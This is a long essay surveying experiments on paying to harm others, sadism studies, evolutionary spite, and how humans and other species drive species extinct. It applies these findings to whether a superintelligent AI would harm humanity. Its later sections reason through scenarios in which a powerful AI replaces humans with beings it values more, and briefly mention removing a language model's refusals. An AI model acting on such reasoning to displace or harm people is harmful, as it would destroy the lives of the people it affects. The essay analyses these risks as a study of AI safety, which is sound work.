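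One sign of an inclination to harm is refusing an easy, harmless alternative. For example, a neighbor's roses shade a man's lettuces. He could move the lettuces in ten minutes, but he spends an hour poisoning the roses.

A hostile man prefers to cause more suffering. Suppose he has already decided to kill someone's roses, and could do it as easily in November as on the eve of the flower show. He will choose the eve of the show because the loss will hurt the owner more, while a man who is indifferent to the owner's suffering won't mind which.

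Someone can pass any of these tests without being hostile. The man may be a rival exhibitor who wants the prize, or he may expect the neighbour to poison his dahlias. He can also fail them and still be mildly hostile, if he doesn't dislike the neighbour enough to give up £5. Much of the skill in designing these experiments is in ruling out motives other than hostility.

### Paying to burn money

Zizzo and Oswald (2001), in *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others’ Incomes?*, put 116 people, mostly students, in groups of four at computers. The players first won money by betting. Two in each group also received bigger stakes and a gift, and everyone knew these were the two whose surnames came first in the alphabet. Those two ended up with about £11 each, and the other two with about £6 each. Each player then had one chance to destroy, or "burn", other players' money anonymously, by giving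 up some of their own, between 2 and 25 per cent of the amount they destroyed.

In the main results, 62.5 per cent of players paid to burn other players' money, and the average player lost almost half of their earnings. Zizzo and Oswald had expected the 25 per cent price to put most people off, but it did not. Among players who seemed to understand the rules and had also heard them explained aloud, 58 per cent still burned money, so confusion explains little of this.

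If paying to burn another player's money shows hostility, then most of these people were hostile to at least one other player. But most burned at least as much of the richest player's money as of the next richest player's, and those without gifts cared whether a rival had won the money or been given it. The players with gifts seem to have burned others' money partly because they expected others to burn theirs.

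In Zizzo's *Fear the Evil Eye*, players could pay to destroy one another's earnings. Only one randomly chosen player's decision took effect, so that player could not lose earnings in return. Almost half still paid to destroy earnings, but they destroyed only about 23 per cent of what the others had earned.

### Destroying money for nothing

Abbink and Sadrieh (2008) gave both players the same expected earnings in *The Pleasure of Being Nasty* to remove unfairness as a motive. Forty students at Tilburg University rated magazine advertisements for pay. After each round, they could destroy up to 80 cents of a partner's money, without cost or gain to themselves. When the partner could see exactly what they had done, they destroyed money in 8.5 per cent of decisions. In another version, chance also destroyed up to €1.60, so a student could usually pass off the destruction as bad luck. The figure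 rose to 39.4 per cent and showed no sign of falling over the rounds.

Abbink and Sadrieh attribute this to an emotional pleasure in being nasty. But because destruction was free, an indifferent student had no reason to prefer destroying money or leaving it alone. Someone who picked at random among the nine possible amounts would have destroyed something eight times out of nine, and half the maximum on average. Students in the hidden version destroyed only a fifth of the maximum. Some may not have cared what happened to their partner's money and may have held back in the open version for fear of retaliation.

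A later experiment by Abbink and Herrmann, which Jeon and Mago describe, is harder to explain in this way. The players met only once and had to pay one unit for every five they destroyed, which an indifferent person would not do. A quarter of them destroyed money when they could hide it, and a tenth did so when they could not.

More than half of the people who secretly destroyed their partner's money expected their partner to destroy theirs. Economists call this motive pre-emptive retaliation. It is more like taking revenge in advance than Hobbes's pre-emption, because destroying the partner's money did nothing to protect one's own.

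Where striking does protect the striker, fear has a much larger effect. In a game by Abbink and de Haan, players could pay to wipe out a partner's earnings and leave the partner unable to strike back. The destruction rate was 77.8 per cent when both players had this power and zero when only one did. Simunovic and colleagues found a similar drop in the share of players who struck, from about half to 4 per cent. When they also offered a shield, most of those who had chosen to strike took the shield instead, as people would if they wanted safety rather than harm.

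Other experiments with powerless victims found more destruction. Kessler and colleagues found that 15.5 per cent of players destroyed money, and Jeon, Mago and Chowdhury found about 11 per cent in an online experiment. They conclude that at least some people destroy out of pure malice. But destroying money cost players nothing in the online experiment, so the 11 per cent could include people who didn't care whether the victim lost money.

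*Experimental insights on antisocial behavior* (Karakostas, Tran and Zizzo, 2025) combined 95 studies with a total of 24,086 participants. People destroyed others' earnings in about 30 per cent of the chances they had. The rate ranged from 14 per cent in cooperation games with rounds of punishment to 60 per cent in "vendetta" games, where players take turns to steal from each other at a loss. Publication bias does not seem to have inflated the results, since published studies reported, if anything, slightly less destruction than unpublished ones. The 30 per cent includes destruction motivated by fear, revenge and protest against unfairness as well as any malice, so it does not measure the share of people who are hostile.

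Some participants may also destroy money because the experiment gives them nothing else to do. Jeon and Mago report that destruction fell significantly when Müller and colleagues gave players another activity alongside the game.

### Insects in a coffee grinder

In *Behavioral Confirmation of Everyday Sadism* (2013), Buckels, Jones and Paulhus looked for people who enjoy doing harm. They asked psychology students to choose one of four unpleasant jobs and had usable data from 71 students.

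| Job | Share who chose it |
|---|---|
| Cleaning dirty toilets | 33.8% |
| Killing bugs | 26.8% |
| Helping the experimenter kill bugs | 26.8% |
| Enduring the pain of ice water | 12.7% |

Participants who chose to kill bugs got a modified coffee grinder and three live pill bugs in cups marked Muffin, Ike and Tootsie. Their task was to drop the bugs in, press down the lid and grind them. The machine made a convincing crunching sound, but a hidden barrier kept the bugs away from the blades.

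The students had also filled in a sadism questionnaire, with items such as "Hurting people is exciting". A rise of one standard deviation in the score roughly doubled the odds of choosing to kill, after controlling for gender, fear of bugs, narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy. Sadism was unrelated to how easily the students felt disgust, so a lack of disgust does not explain why high scorers were more likely to kill. High scorers who killed bugs also reported more pleasure afterwards than high scorers who did not, whereas killing made no difference to the pleasure of low scorers.

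The choice of job resembles the test of the harmless alternative, but the alternatives had drawbacks of their own. Grinding three bugs takes a minute and cleaning a toilet takes longer, so an indifferent student might well have picked the grinder. The 19 students who did so were therefore not necessarily sadists, and the evidence for sadism is the link between their choice and the questionnaire. That link is fragile, because it was no longer statistically significant when Buckels and colleagues left gender and fear of bugs out of the analysis. They also compared the pleasure ratings of people who had just used the grinder with those of some who had done nothing, because the experimenters excused everyone who chose toilets or ice water. *Conflict experience and resolution underlying obedience to authority* notes that other researchers have used bug-killing tasks to measure obedience, so some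 students may also have killed the bugs because a psychologist seemed to want it.

A later experiment made sparing the animals much easier. In *On the Relation of Boredom and Sadistic Aggression*, Pfattheicher, Lazarević and colleagues studied what bored people will do to others. According to Young (2022) in *People behave more sadistically when they're bored*, 129 people each sat in a cubicle with three named maggots and a sham grinder, and watched either twenty minutes of waterfall footage or a documentary about the Alps. They were free to grind the maggots, but only 13 did, and 12 of those were watching the waterfall.

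The same team let bored people change a stranger's payment. When they could either add or take away money, boredom led to more cuts only among those who scored high on sadism. When they could only take money away, boredom led to more cuts even among the lowest scorers. The low scorers apparently made those cuts because they wanted something to happen and had no kinder way to get it.

Buckels and colleagues ran a second experiment to test whether people would work for the chance to harm someone. Another 71 students played a reaction game in which the winner of each round could blast the loser with noise. The opponent was fictitious and always set the blast at zero. When blasting took no extra work, students who scored high on sadism or on psychopathy gave stronger blasts. Other students had to count letters in pages of nonsense text before each blast, and in that group only sadism predicted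 who would do the work. This pattern is what we would expect if sadists want the harm and callous people merely don't mind it. But with only 39 students in that group, the result fell short of the usual standard of significance (*p* = 0.08).

The loudness of the noise also gives some evidence on whether sadists want more suffering. People with high sadism scores tended to turn the noise up once they saw that the opponent would not retaliate. *Sadism and Aggressive Behavior*, a much larger project covering eight studies and 2,255 people, found that sadists enjoyed their aggression only to the extent that they believed the victim had suffered, whereas an indifferent person's pleasure would not depend on the victim's pain. The sadists' mood got worse afterwards.

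### Revenge, rank and pleasure

People who are not sadists can also want to hurt someone. Quansah and Gagnon (2023) point out in *Toward an Integrative Approach to the Study of Positive-Affect-Related Aggression* that even very non-violent people may enjoy retaliating after a betrayal. A person seeking revenge wants a particular person to suffer for a particular act, and may be kind to everyone else.

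Revenge often depends on moral beliefs. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the Japanese government asked businesses to close temporarily. Takahashi and Tanaka, whose work Jeon and Mago review, found that people would pay to reduce donations to shops that had stayed open. When they learned that a shop was taking precautions or was close to bankruptcy, the extra reductions disappeared. These people were hostile because they thought the shopkeepers had done wrong, so hostility does not require a lack of morality.

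Rivalry for rank can look like malice too. A runner who wants to finish first gains a place if the leader falls, but would gain the same place by running faster. The fall is only a means to winning, so the runner gains nothing from it if the leader is in another race. Experimenters could distinguish such a person from a malicious one by letting participants increase their own earnings instead of destroying a rival's. However, competitive motives may persist after a contest ends. Jauernig and colleagues let players destroy each other's earnings after a contest and found that the contest itself increased the destruction.

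Scarcity seems to have a similar effect. Prediger and colleagues compared herders in southern Namibia who had similar cultures but pastures of different quality. On poor land, 40 per cent paid to destroy another herder's money, against 23 per cent on better land. Fear was part of the reason, but among herders who did not expect to lose anything themselves, 22 per cent on poor land and 7 per cent on better land still paid to do it.

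### When evolution favours spite

Biologists use "spite" for behaviour that lowers the lifetime reproduction of both the actor and the victim. Natural selection should normally remove it. In 1970 the biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out when it would not. By his rule, selection favours a behaviour when

*RB* − *C* > 0,

where *C* is the cost to the actor, *B* is the benefit to the other and *R* is their genetic relatedness. Harm makes *B* negative, so if *C* is positive the sum can exceed zero only when *R* is negative as well. Relatedness is negative when the victim shares fewer of the actor's genes than an average member of the population.

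Suppose that an attack lowers the actor's fitness by 1 and the victim's by 10. The actor's relatedness to an average member of the population, *R*, is 0, so attacking one has a net effect of −1 on the actor's inclusive fitness. If the victim is slightly less related than average, at *R* = −0.05, the net effect is still negative, at 0.5 − 1 = −0.5. At *R* = −0.2 it is 2 − 1 = 1, and spite can spread, because the victim's death leaves more food or space for the actor's relatives. Harm that lowers the actor's own fitness therefore doesn't evolve just because the victim is unrelated.

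Hamilton thought such conditions too rare to matter much. In *Spite and the scale of competition* (2004), Andy Gardner and Stuart West showed that they are less restrictive than biologists had assumed, particularly when animals compete mainly with their neighbours. If competition is spread over a whole population, the actor's relatives get only a small share of the resources freed by harming the victim. In *Kin discrimination, negative relatedness, and how to distinguish between selfishness and spite* (2020), Patel, West and Biernaskie added that the actor must be able to direct the harm at non-relatives. In earlier models that seemed to show spite evolving without this ability, the actor itself gained from having fewer competitors, which makes the harm selfish.

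The standard example is bacteria that make poisons called bacteriocins, which kill competing strains and sometimes the producer. According to *The adaptive evolution of virulence*, models predict that bacteria make the most poison when an infection contains a moderate mix of strains, because there are then both relatives to benefit from the killing and competitors to kill. The wasp *Copidosoma floridanum*, whose soldier larvae kill other larvae inside the caterpillar they share, is another well-known but less secure example. *Higher aggression towards closer relatives by soldier larvae in a polyembryonic wasp* reports the opposite of what the simple theory predicts, and Otsuki, Uka and colleagues (2019) argue in *Mass killing by female soldier larvae is adaptive* that the killing benefits even the males who die.

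Biological spite is not the same as a hostile inclination, since bacteria can be spiteful in the biological sense but have no motives. A vengeful person may also have a hostile inclination without being spiteful in that sense, if a reputation for revenge keeps enemies away and leaves the person better off.

### What a lack of concern adds

Each of these sources of hostility gives the agent something new, such as a grievance, a rival or a taste for other people's pain. An agent doesn't acquire any of these merely by ceasing to care about others. Bauer et al., in *Nastiness in Groups*, likewise call being nasty "a substantial step" from being self-regarding.

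In people, a lack of concern and a taste for cruelty tend to go together. In the noise experiment, students with higher sadism scores had less sympathy for others (a correlation of −0.56). But low empathy does not account for all of the cruelty. *Disentangling Counter‐Empathy* found that enjoyment of other people's emotional pain predicted willingness to cause it, even among people with equal empathy.

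Concern for others can restrain a hostile motive. *Sadism and Personality Disorders* describes an earlier bug-killing experiment in which people who felt more similar to the bugs killed fewer of them. In experiments with more than 10,000 people, Bauer and his colleagues found that about 4 per cent destroyed a stranger's money when deciding alone, and about 13 per cent when deciding in a group. Jeon and Mago attribute the rise to shared responsibility, which makes people feel less guilty about doing harm. If so, weakening the restraint roughly tripled the share of people who did harm, but about 87 per cent still did none. Many of them no doubt still had scruples, so we cannot infer from this how many would have destroyed the money if they had none.

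## How species treat other species

People who compare a superintelligent machine to a human among ants draw on a wider belief about how species treat one another. As far as anyone can tell, most animals have no morality towards other species, so they are a natural example of agents without moral restrictions. Humans are a more complicated example, because most of them care about animals at least a little.

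### Hunting and fighting

The Austrian zoologist Konrad Lorenz thought that a lion killing an antelope is not angry with it. In his book *On Aggression*, published in English in 1966, he used "aggression" to mean the fighting instinct. The Spectator's *Fighting Instinct* (1966) explained that animals normally direct this instinct at their own species, and that Lorenz distinguished it from attacking to eat. According to *On Aggression* (1967), a review of the book in the British Journal of Psychiatry, Lorenz held that hunting does not put a predator in an aggressive mood. The animal that looks aggressive is more often the prey, when it turns to defend itself.

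Lorenz's best-known example is the coral reef. Thousands of species may live peacefully on a stretch of reef that has room for only one fish of a particular kind. That fish rams any newcomer with the same colours but ignores nearly all other animals. Fish of its own kind need exactly the same food and shelter, unlike most of its other neighbours.

Experiments on cats support the distinction between hunting and fighting. Moyer (1968), in *Kinds of Aggression and their Physiological Basis*, described experiments in which researchers electrically stimulated a cat's hypothalamus, a region deep in the brain. When they stimulated the outer part, the cat ignored the experimenter and attacked a rat, with few signs of rage. When they stimulated the inner part, it ignored the rat and tried to attack the experimenter. Moyer also treated fear as a separate cause of attack. A frightened animal first tries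 to escape and fights only when cornered, much like the strangers in the earlier model who strike only if they cannot leave.

Predators therefore usually harm their prey to get food. But Moyer noted that many predators keep killing when they are full, so something about catching prey other than the meal must attract them. This is closer to a hostile inclination, though probably not the same thing. A cat will also chase a ball of wool, which cannot suffer, so the chase itself seems to attract it.

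### Carnivores that kill carnivores

Predators also kill one another. In *Interspecific Killing among Mammalian Carnivores*, Palomares and Caro (1999) searched the scientific literature for confirmed cases and found 97 pairs of species in which one had killed the other, involving 27 killer species and 54 victim species. Leopards killed 13 other species, wolves 12, and lions and red foxes nine each.

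The share of deaths caused by other predators varies widely. Lions, hyenas and leopards caused 68 per cent of the deaths of young cheetahs in Tanzania, while red foxes caused 4 per cent of the deaths of American martens in Ontario.

Palomares and Caro suggest that the killer might get a meal, reduce competition for food, or remove an animal that might kill it or its young. A meal cannot be the whole explanation, because only ten of the 21 killer species for which they had information always ate at least part of the victim. Eight did so sometimes and three never did. In one study, a cougar killed a coyote near another carcass and left the coyote uneaten, but cougars ate four coyotes they had killed elsewhere. Two-thirds of the 36 killings with a known date happened between November and March, when prey is scarce, although researchers may have found more bodies then because they could follow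 tracks in the snow.

Some plant-eaters also kill their competitors. John Hoogland and Charles Brown (2016) reported that white-tailed prairie dogs kill ground squirrels, which eat the same plants, and leave the bodies uneaten. This need not be spiteful, since a prairie dog with fewer rivals has more grass. Curveira-Santos, Gigliotti and colleagues (2022), in *Broad aggressive interactions among African carnivores*, suggest that competition is not the only cause of such killing among carnivores. Danger to the killer's young is another plausible cause.

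Whether a carnivore kills another seems to depend heavily on the effort and risk involved. *Which Carnivores Kill Other Carnivores* (2006) reports that Emiliano Donadio and Steven Buskirk found the relative size of the two animals "overwhelmingly important". In Palomares and Caro's data, the largest victims of solitary hunters weighed on average about half as much as the killer. Carnivores that live in groups killed animals almost four times their own weight on average, and in one case 12 times. In south-western Spain, lynxes kill foxes, mongooses and other animals weighing between 2 and 7 kilograms, but leave badgers of 7 to 9 kilograms alone, probably because badgers are harder and riskier to kill.

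Weaker species often survive by keeping away from stronger ones. Cheetahs and African wild dogs avoid places with many lions, and red foxes live along the edges of coyotes' ranges. Weaker species that have nowhere to go can be wiped out, as some populations of arctic foxes on islands were by red foxes. But red foxes sometimes share dens with badgers, and researchers who watched them closely saw only a few killings.

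### Killing more than they can eat

A fox that gets into a henhouse may kill every bird but carry off only one. The biologist Hans Kruuk introduced the term *surplus killing* for this in 1972. Stuart's *The incidence of surplus killing by Panthera pardus and Felis caracal* quotes Kruuk's definition, which requires that neither the killer nor its offspring or companions eat anything from the kill.

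The International Wolf Center's *What is surplus killing, and why do wolves do it?* describes two wolves in Sweden that killed 40 reindeer in two weeks, eight of them in one night. It was snowing heavily that night, and the tracks suggested that most of the reindeer had not tried to run.

Kruuk argued that a full stomach stops a predator from searching for prey, but not from killing prey right in front of it. Normally this is enough to end the killing, because the remaining prey runs away and the predator would have to search again. Hens in a locked shed cannot run away, so a fox can keep killing them after it is full. Wildlife Online's *Do foxes kill for fun?* similarly treats surplus killing as a response to particular circumstances, and denies that foxes do it out of spite.

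If Kruuk is right, the fox has a strong tendency to kill hens when they are close, but it doesn't want there to be fewer hens. A fox that hated hens would go looking for them even after it had eaten. This distinction is little comfort to the farmer, because the fox has still killed far more birds than its hunger could explain. It would therefore be wrong to argue that predators are safe because they take only what they need.

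Dolphins' motives for harming other species are harder to judge. According to Discover Wildlife, researchers recorded ten attacks by dolphins on manatee calves between 1999 and 2020, and at least two of the calves died. Dolphins don't eat manatees, and the calves were no threat to them. Witnesses thought the dolphins had nothing to gain. The dolphins may have been playing, practising or mistaking the calves for something else, but they may also have enjoyed hurting them. Nobody has tested whether the dolphins would prefer a harmless alternative.

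### What has driven species extinct

Humans have exterminated far more species than any other animal has, and mostly without intending to.

*Extinction rates have slowed across many plant and animal groups, study shows* (Stolte, 2025) describes a study by Kristen Saban and John Wiens of 912 plant and animal species that went extinct in the past 500 years. The most common cause on islands was species that people had brought with them, such as rats, pigs and goats, while on continents it was habitat loss. Mongabay's *A slowdown, not salvation* (2025) adds that nearly two-thirds of the 912 species lived only on islands, and that exploitation, which includes hunting, played a smaller part than introduced species or habitat loss.

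The harm people do to other species through habitat loss and introduced species is mostly a by-product of other activities. *Biocultural aspects of species extinctions* (Ladle, Alves-Martins and colleagues, 2023) classes both as side effects of farming, trade, transport and recreation. For example, rats from a ship may swim ashore and eat the eggs of a flightless bird, although the captain intended neither to carry rats nor to harm the birds.

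Researchers disagree about how many extinctions introduced species have caused. The highest figure comes from IPBES, an intergovernmental body that assesses the state of nature. Its *Summary for policymakers of the thematic assessment of invasive alien species* (Roy, Pauchard and colleagues, 2023) concludes that introduced species contributed to 60 per cent of recorded extinctions. In *The Link Between Invasive Alien Species and Extinction*, Peh and Bird (2026) examined 981 extinctions on the International Union for Conservation of Nature's Red List of endangered species and found a much smaller share. *Scientists' warning on invasive alien species* gives figures in between.

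| | Introduced species were the only cause | Introduced species were at least one cause |
|---|---|---|
| Roy and colleagues | 16% | 60% |
| *Scientists' warning on invasive alien species* | – | 33% of animals, 25% of plants |
| Peh and Bird | 9% | 22%, or 35% with likely and possible cases |

Some of the gap probably comes from how researchers classify uncertain cases. Peh and Bird mention an earlier dispute in which a second team reanalysed the first team's data and raised the share from 2 to 25 per cent. Hardly anybody who introduced a species was trying to wipe out another, whichever figure is right.

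People trying to kill one species have sometimes wiped out others by accident. Peh and Bird describe the rosy wolfsnail, a predatory snail that people took to several Pacific islands to control the giant African land snail, a crop pest. In less than ten years, the wolfsnail had wiped out 51 species of small native tree snail.

Habitat loss is now the main threat. The IUCN reported in October 2025 that 61 per cent of bird species were declining, most often because farming and logging were destroying or damaging their habitat. According to Artensterben, a website about extinct animals, the Red List covered 175,909 species by 2026 and classed 49,505 of them as threatened.

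People who hunt and fish harm animals as a means to an end. Steller's sea cow, a relative of the manatee that grew to about eight metres, lived around islands in the North Pacific. *Marine conservation palaeobiology* attributes its extinction to overhunting. Hunters wiped it out within about 27 years of its discovery by Europeans in 1741. They killed the animals for meat, but nobody benefited from the extinction, which deprived later hunters of a supply of food.

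Sometimes, though, people's interest in a species grows as it disappears. Ladle and colleagues describe how collectors pay more for a rare animal, which gives hunters a reason to look for the last few. A collector who loves a butterfly species and pays a fortune for one of the last specimens gives hunters the same reason to catch it as someone who hates butterflies and pays for each dead one.

### Species that people set out to destroy

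The broad causes listed in these studies do not show how many species people deliberately exterminated. The Red List, for example, puts the persecution of pests in the same category as hunting for food and logging. But individual cases of deliberate extermination are well documented.

The thylacine was a striped marsupial about the size of a large dog. Lorenz thought that dingoes had driven it out of mainland Australia by competing with it, but it survived in Tasmania, which had no dingoes. Sheep farmers there blamed it for killing their sheep. The Van Diemen's Land Company offered bounties on it from 1830. Between 1888 and 1909 the Tasmanian government paid 2,184 bounties, at £1 for each dead adult and ten shillings for each dead young one. The last known thylacine died in Hobart Zoo in September 1936, two months after the government gave the species legal protection. Wild dogs, habitat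 loss and perhaps disease had also reduced its numbers.

The government paid £1 for each dead thylacine because it expected to save sheep. It therefore expected to gain, so the bounty doesn't pass the earlier test of paying to harm. The trappers wanted the pound. If a fence had kept thylacines away from the flocks more cheaply, a government that only wanted to protect sheep would have built it. The government stopped paying once few people were bringing any in, which also suggests that cost was the main motive. Someone who hated thylacines would have offered more for each as they became harder to find.

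Hatred may still have played a part. Robert Paddle's history *The Last Tasmanian Tiger* argues that farmers greatly exaggerated their losses and blamed thylacines for damage done by dogs and poor management. The farmers may have sincerely feared thylacines, or they may have used that fear as an excuse to kill an animal they already disliked, and bounty records don't show which.

Smallpox is the clearest case of a successful extermination. The virus killed about three in ten people who caught it. From 1967 the World Health Organization ran an intensified campaign in which health workers found each outbreak and vaccinated the people around it, so the virus had nobody left to infect. The last natural case was in Somalia in 1977, and the organisation declared the disease eradicated in 1980.

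People had every reason to fear smallpox, and vaccinating everyone for ever would have been expensive. Many of them no doubt hated it too. But governments did not pursue the virus to the very end. Laboratories in the United States and Russia still keep samples, and governments have repeatedly postponed destroying them, partly because some scientists want them for research. An agent that wanted the virus gone for its own sake would have burned the samples long ago. (Most people think a virus has no welfare, so nobody weighed its interests against ours in the first place.)

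Conservationists exterminated the rats on Pinzón, one of the Galápagos Islands. According to UC Santa Cruz (2016), the rats had eaten tortoise hatchlings for 150 years, and no young tortoises were surviving in the wild. Once the rats were gone, hatchlings began to survive again. The conservationists killed the rats because they cared about the tortoises, not out of hatred or fear for human safety, and money was hardly a motive.

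In all three cases, someone wanted a population gone to protect something else, whether sheep, human lives or tortoises. The killing was pre-emptive, since the victims would have gone on doing damage. The same was true in Idaho, where, according to the International Wolf Center, US federal agents killed a pack of nine wolves that had killed 70 sheep in one night.

### Extinction by genome modification

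Biologists are developing cheaper ways to exterminate a species, but an older method already works well. American scientists developed it for the New World screwworm, a fly whose maggots eat the living flesh of cattle, deer and sometimes people. They bred the flies in factories, sterilised them with radiation and released them. A female normally mates only once, so if she mates with a sterile male, she has no offspring.

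Suppose a wild population has 1,000 males and 1,000 females, and each female who mates with a fertile male leaves five daughters and five sons. If people release 9,000 sterile males, only one male in ten is fertile, so about 100 females breed and leave 500 daughters. If people release another 9,000 in the next generation, only about one male in 19 is fertile, and the number of daughters falls to about 130. If the releases continue, it falls to about 10 in the following generation, and then to none.

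This method removed the screwworm from the United States, Mexico and most of Central America, but the fly has since spread north again, and it still lives in South America. Genetic engineering could in principle eradicate the fly entirely. An ordinary gene passes to about half of an animal's offspring, but a *gene drive* is a piece of DNA that copies itself so that nearly all of them inherit it. If the drive also makes females sterile, it can spread until too few fertile females remain to sustain the population. In 2018 Andrea Crisanti's team at Imperial College London used a gene drive to wipe out caged populations of *Anopheles gambiae*, a mosquito that carries malaria, within 11 generations.

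In May 2025 the ethicist Gregory Kaebnick and colleagues asked in the journal *Science* whether people should ever use genetic engineering to exterminate a species. They considered the screwworm, the malaria mosquito, and the rats and mice that people have introduced to islands. They concluded that it might be acceptable, but only extremely rarely.

The screwworm causes terrible suffering to livestock and wild animals, so even someone who values every species might think this one does too much harm. In the mosquito's case, the target is the malaria parasite. Scientists don't need to exterminate the mosquito if they can make it unable to carry the parasite or reduce its numbers in a few places. Mice and rats are a problem on certain islands but are native elsewhere, so a gene drive that escaped from an island might destroy a species nobody wanted to lose.

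People in this debate give some weight to the existence of the screwworm, even though the fly eats animals alive. If they gave it none, they would need to discuss only the savings, the expense and the risk of side effects.

### Whether most species have little to fear

One species rarely exterminates another, which could reassure an optimist about AI. Such an optimist thinks relations between species usually settle into one of three stable patterns, even when the species want different things.

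In some pairs, both sides benefit. In Ethiopia, gelada monkeys let wolves walk among their young, and the wolves leave the young monkeys alone, apparently because they catch more rodents near the herd. People could wipe out bees, which sometimes sting them, but have a good reason to keep them as pollinators. In other pairs, each side finds it easier to keep away. Swimmers avoid jellyfish because killing them all would be far more trouble. The largest group is pairs that have nothing to do with each other. Most people never harm plankton on purpose or even think about it.

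The optimist adds that greater ability should not change these proportions. A machine that could easily exterminate people could also easily avoid them, trade with them or get its energy elsewhere. Destroying an enemy also tends to get harder as the survivors hide and fight back. So a powerful AI with goals of its own would probably cooperate with us, avoid us or ignore us. The optimist grants that an AI that ignored us could still kill us if its goals required the Earth, but regards this as one possibility among many.

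This argument is persuasive against the view that strong species normally set out to destroy weak ones. But some of the examples don't fit. The argument is supposed to be about situations where every agent is powerful, and neither bees nor plankton can do much to stop us. They are examples of a strong species living alongside weaker ones that are useful to it or out of its way.

Counting every species also gives a misleading idea of the risk. Suppose a country has 1,000 species, and people have a use for the habitat of only 50. They wipe out 40 of these 50 and never touch the other 950. The country loses 4 per cent of its species, but a species whose habitat people could use had an 80 per cent chance of extinction. To apply the record to an AI, we would need to know whether people would be more like the 950 or the 50. Soares thinks an AI would want our sunlight and our atoms, which would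 put us among the 50, and the abundance of plankton is not evidence against this.

Biologists have had a similar argument about how to measure extinction. Wiens and Saban estimated how much of the world's life has gone extinct, and the biologist Robert Cowie and two colleagues objected that the estimate divided known extinctions by the number of all known species. Experts have never evaluated most mollusc species to see whether they still exist. Of the roughly 6,000 they have evaluated, about 300, or 5 per cent, are extinct. Dividing by all known mollusc species makes the loss look far smaller. *Recent extinctions of plant and animal genera are rare, localized, and decelerated* (Wiens and Saban, 2025) gives both kinds of figure for genera, which are groups of related species. Extinct genera made up 0.45 per cent of genera with at least one evaluated species and 0.05 per cent of all genera.

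A count of extinct species leaves out most of the animals that died. *The past and future human impact on mammalian diversity* lists 80 mammal species that have disappeared since 1500, little more than 1 per cent of the total, and about 5,700 are still living. But *Circling the drain* estimates that land vertebrates weighed about 300 million tonnes 11,000 years ago, when nearly all of them were wild. By 2015 the total had grown to 1,850 million tonnes, of which domestic animals made up 76 per cent, humans 23 per cent and wild animals only 1 per cent. (The figures leave out birds, amphibians and seals.) Wild animals therefore weighed roughly 18 million tonnes in 2015, about 94 per cent less than 11,000 years ago.

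People kill enormous numbers of mosquitoes, but the optimist counts our relations with them as stable because mosquitoes as a group are in no danger. Most people would want a stricter test, since by this one an AI that killed seven billion people and left the rest alone would have a stable relationship with humanity.

Power also matters, although greater power is harmless to bystanders as long as the powerful agent soon has enough. Suppose that a new field is worth 10 units of effort to a farmer. Clearing a forest would take 12 units and terracing a bare hillside would take 5, so the farmer terraces the hillside. New machines then cut both figures by nine-tenths, to 1.2 and 0.5. A farmer who wants only one field still chooses the hillside, and the birds in the forest are unharmed. But a farmer who can use two fields now clears the forest as well, because the second field is worth more to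 him than the effort of clearing it.

Extermination can get easier as the victims become fewer. When people use sterile flies to exterminate a fly population, the same 9,000 sterile males outnumber the shrinking population by more and more. Hunting, by contrast, gets harder because the hunter has to search longer for each animal.

Human beings are much more powerful than they were in 1900, yet Saban and Wiens found that extinctions peaked about a century ago and have since declined in plants, arthropods and land vertebrates. One likely reason is that many of the most vulnerable island species had already died out. Another, according to Wiens, is that many people are working hard to save species. Mongabay cites a review of 665 conservation trials by Penny Langhammer and colleagues, in which about two-thirds of the measures either helped wildlife or slowed its decline. An indifferent agent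 would not have tried any of these measures, so this part of the slowdown is not evidence of how such an agent would behave as it grew stronger.

### Where the analogy breaks

Humans are not indifferent to other species. They set up nature reserves, give money to save pandas and argue about whether it would be wrong to exterminate a species of maggot. This concern is uneven, and less popular species don't benefit much from it. Ladle and colleagues report that mammals and birds get much more attention than other equally threatened animals, and that plants with attractive flowers get more funding whatever their risk of extinction. Still, even weak and uneven concern has saved some species, so an indifferent agent with our abilities would probably have exterminated more species than we have.

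Some of our restraint is self-interested, because we depend on other species to eat, breathe and farm. A machine that ran on sunlight and built its own parts might not need any living thing.

Some differences also favour people. Ants can't explain what they want or agree to stay out of the kitchen, as Grace pointed out. Conitzer notes in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* that humans and ants both evolved, whereas people make AI. Its makers can at least try to give it some concern for people.

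Conitzer uses the comparison to show how such an attempt could go wrong. He imagines ants that have somehow given people a deep satisfaction in killing anteaters. The people breed anteaters on enormous farms and release them beside the colonies to enjoy spearing them. Some of the anteaters eat many ants first, and the people are sincerely sad about it. The people neither hate the ants nor are indifferent to them, but the ants would have been better off without the people.

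It is also hard to use humans as a model of an agent without morality, because people usually justify what they do to animals in moral terms. People kill tens of billions of farm animals a year, yet many think cruelty to animals is wrong. Engineers planning a hydroelectric dam may consider the families in the valley, the fish and perhaps a rare orchid, but nobody adds up the harm to squirrels. Most of those engineers would still be upset to see someone torture a squirrel. They have a moral restriction on harming squirrels, but they override it very easily because they give squirrels little moral weight.

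We consider ourselves more important than squirrels by standards such as intelligence, richness of experience or capacity for happiness. By the same standards, some possible beings might rank as far above us as we rank above squirrels. A powerful AI that learned these standards from us might decide to use the Earth for those beings. It would not need to hate us to do this, and it might still give sensible answers to every ordinary moral question about puppies, hospitals and charity.

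In the earlier model, an agent destroys another when the gain minus the effort exceeds the weight it gives the other's life (*g* − *c* > *w*). Suppose an AI values a human life at 1, as the kindest agent in the table did, but could use the same resources to support a new being it values at 1,000. If replacing the human takes an effort of 2, the net gain is 998, so the AI does it. An indifferent AI that cared only about paperclips, and could make just one paperclip worth 1 from those resources, would leave the human alone because the effort would exceed the gain. The AI with morals does more harm here because its moral views determine both the weight it gives the human's life and the gain from replacing the human.

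One reply is that all beings above a certain level count equally, so no being, however clever, can outrank a human. This would stop an AI from sacrificing one person for one superior being, but not from replacing a person with two beings just above the level if the two together used fewer resources than the person. An AI might instead hold that killing someone who exists is much worse than failing to create someone who does not. This common human view would protect people better, though perhaps not if the superior beings already existed and needed the same planet.

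A different proposal is to give AI a specific commitment to the survival of humanity. This would be openly partial, much as a country defends its own citizens whether or not they are more deserving than other people. The conservationists on Pinzón were partial in the same way, favoring tortoises over rats without asking which was the higher form of life. The commitment would protect humans for as long as the AI kept it, but it would not protect other species.

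## What happens when the moral restriction is missing or removed

Very few people have no moral restriction at all. But some people stop believing in morality, some seem to have little moral feeling, and researchers can train a language model to comply with requests it would normally refuse. The behavior of these people and models is the closest thing we have to direct evidence about agents without a moral restriction.

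### If nothing were right

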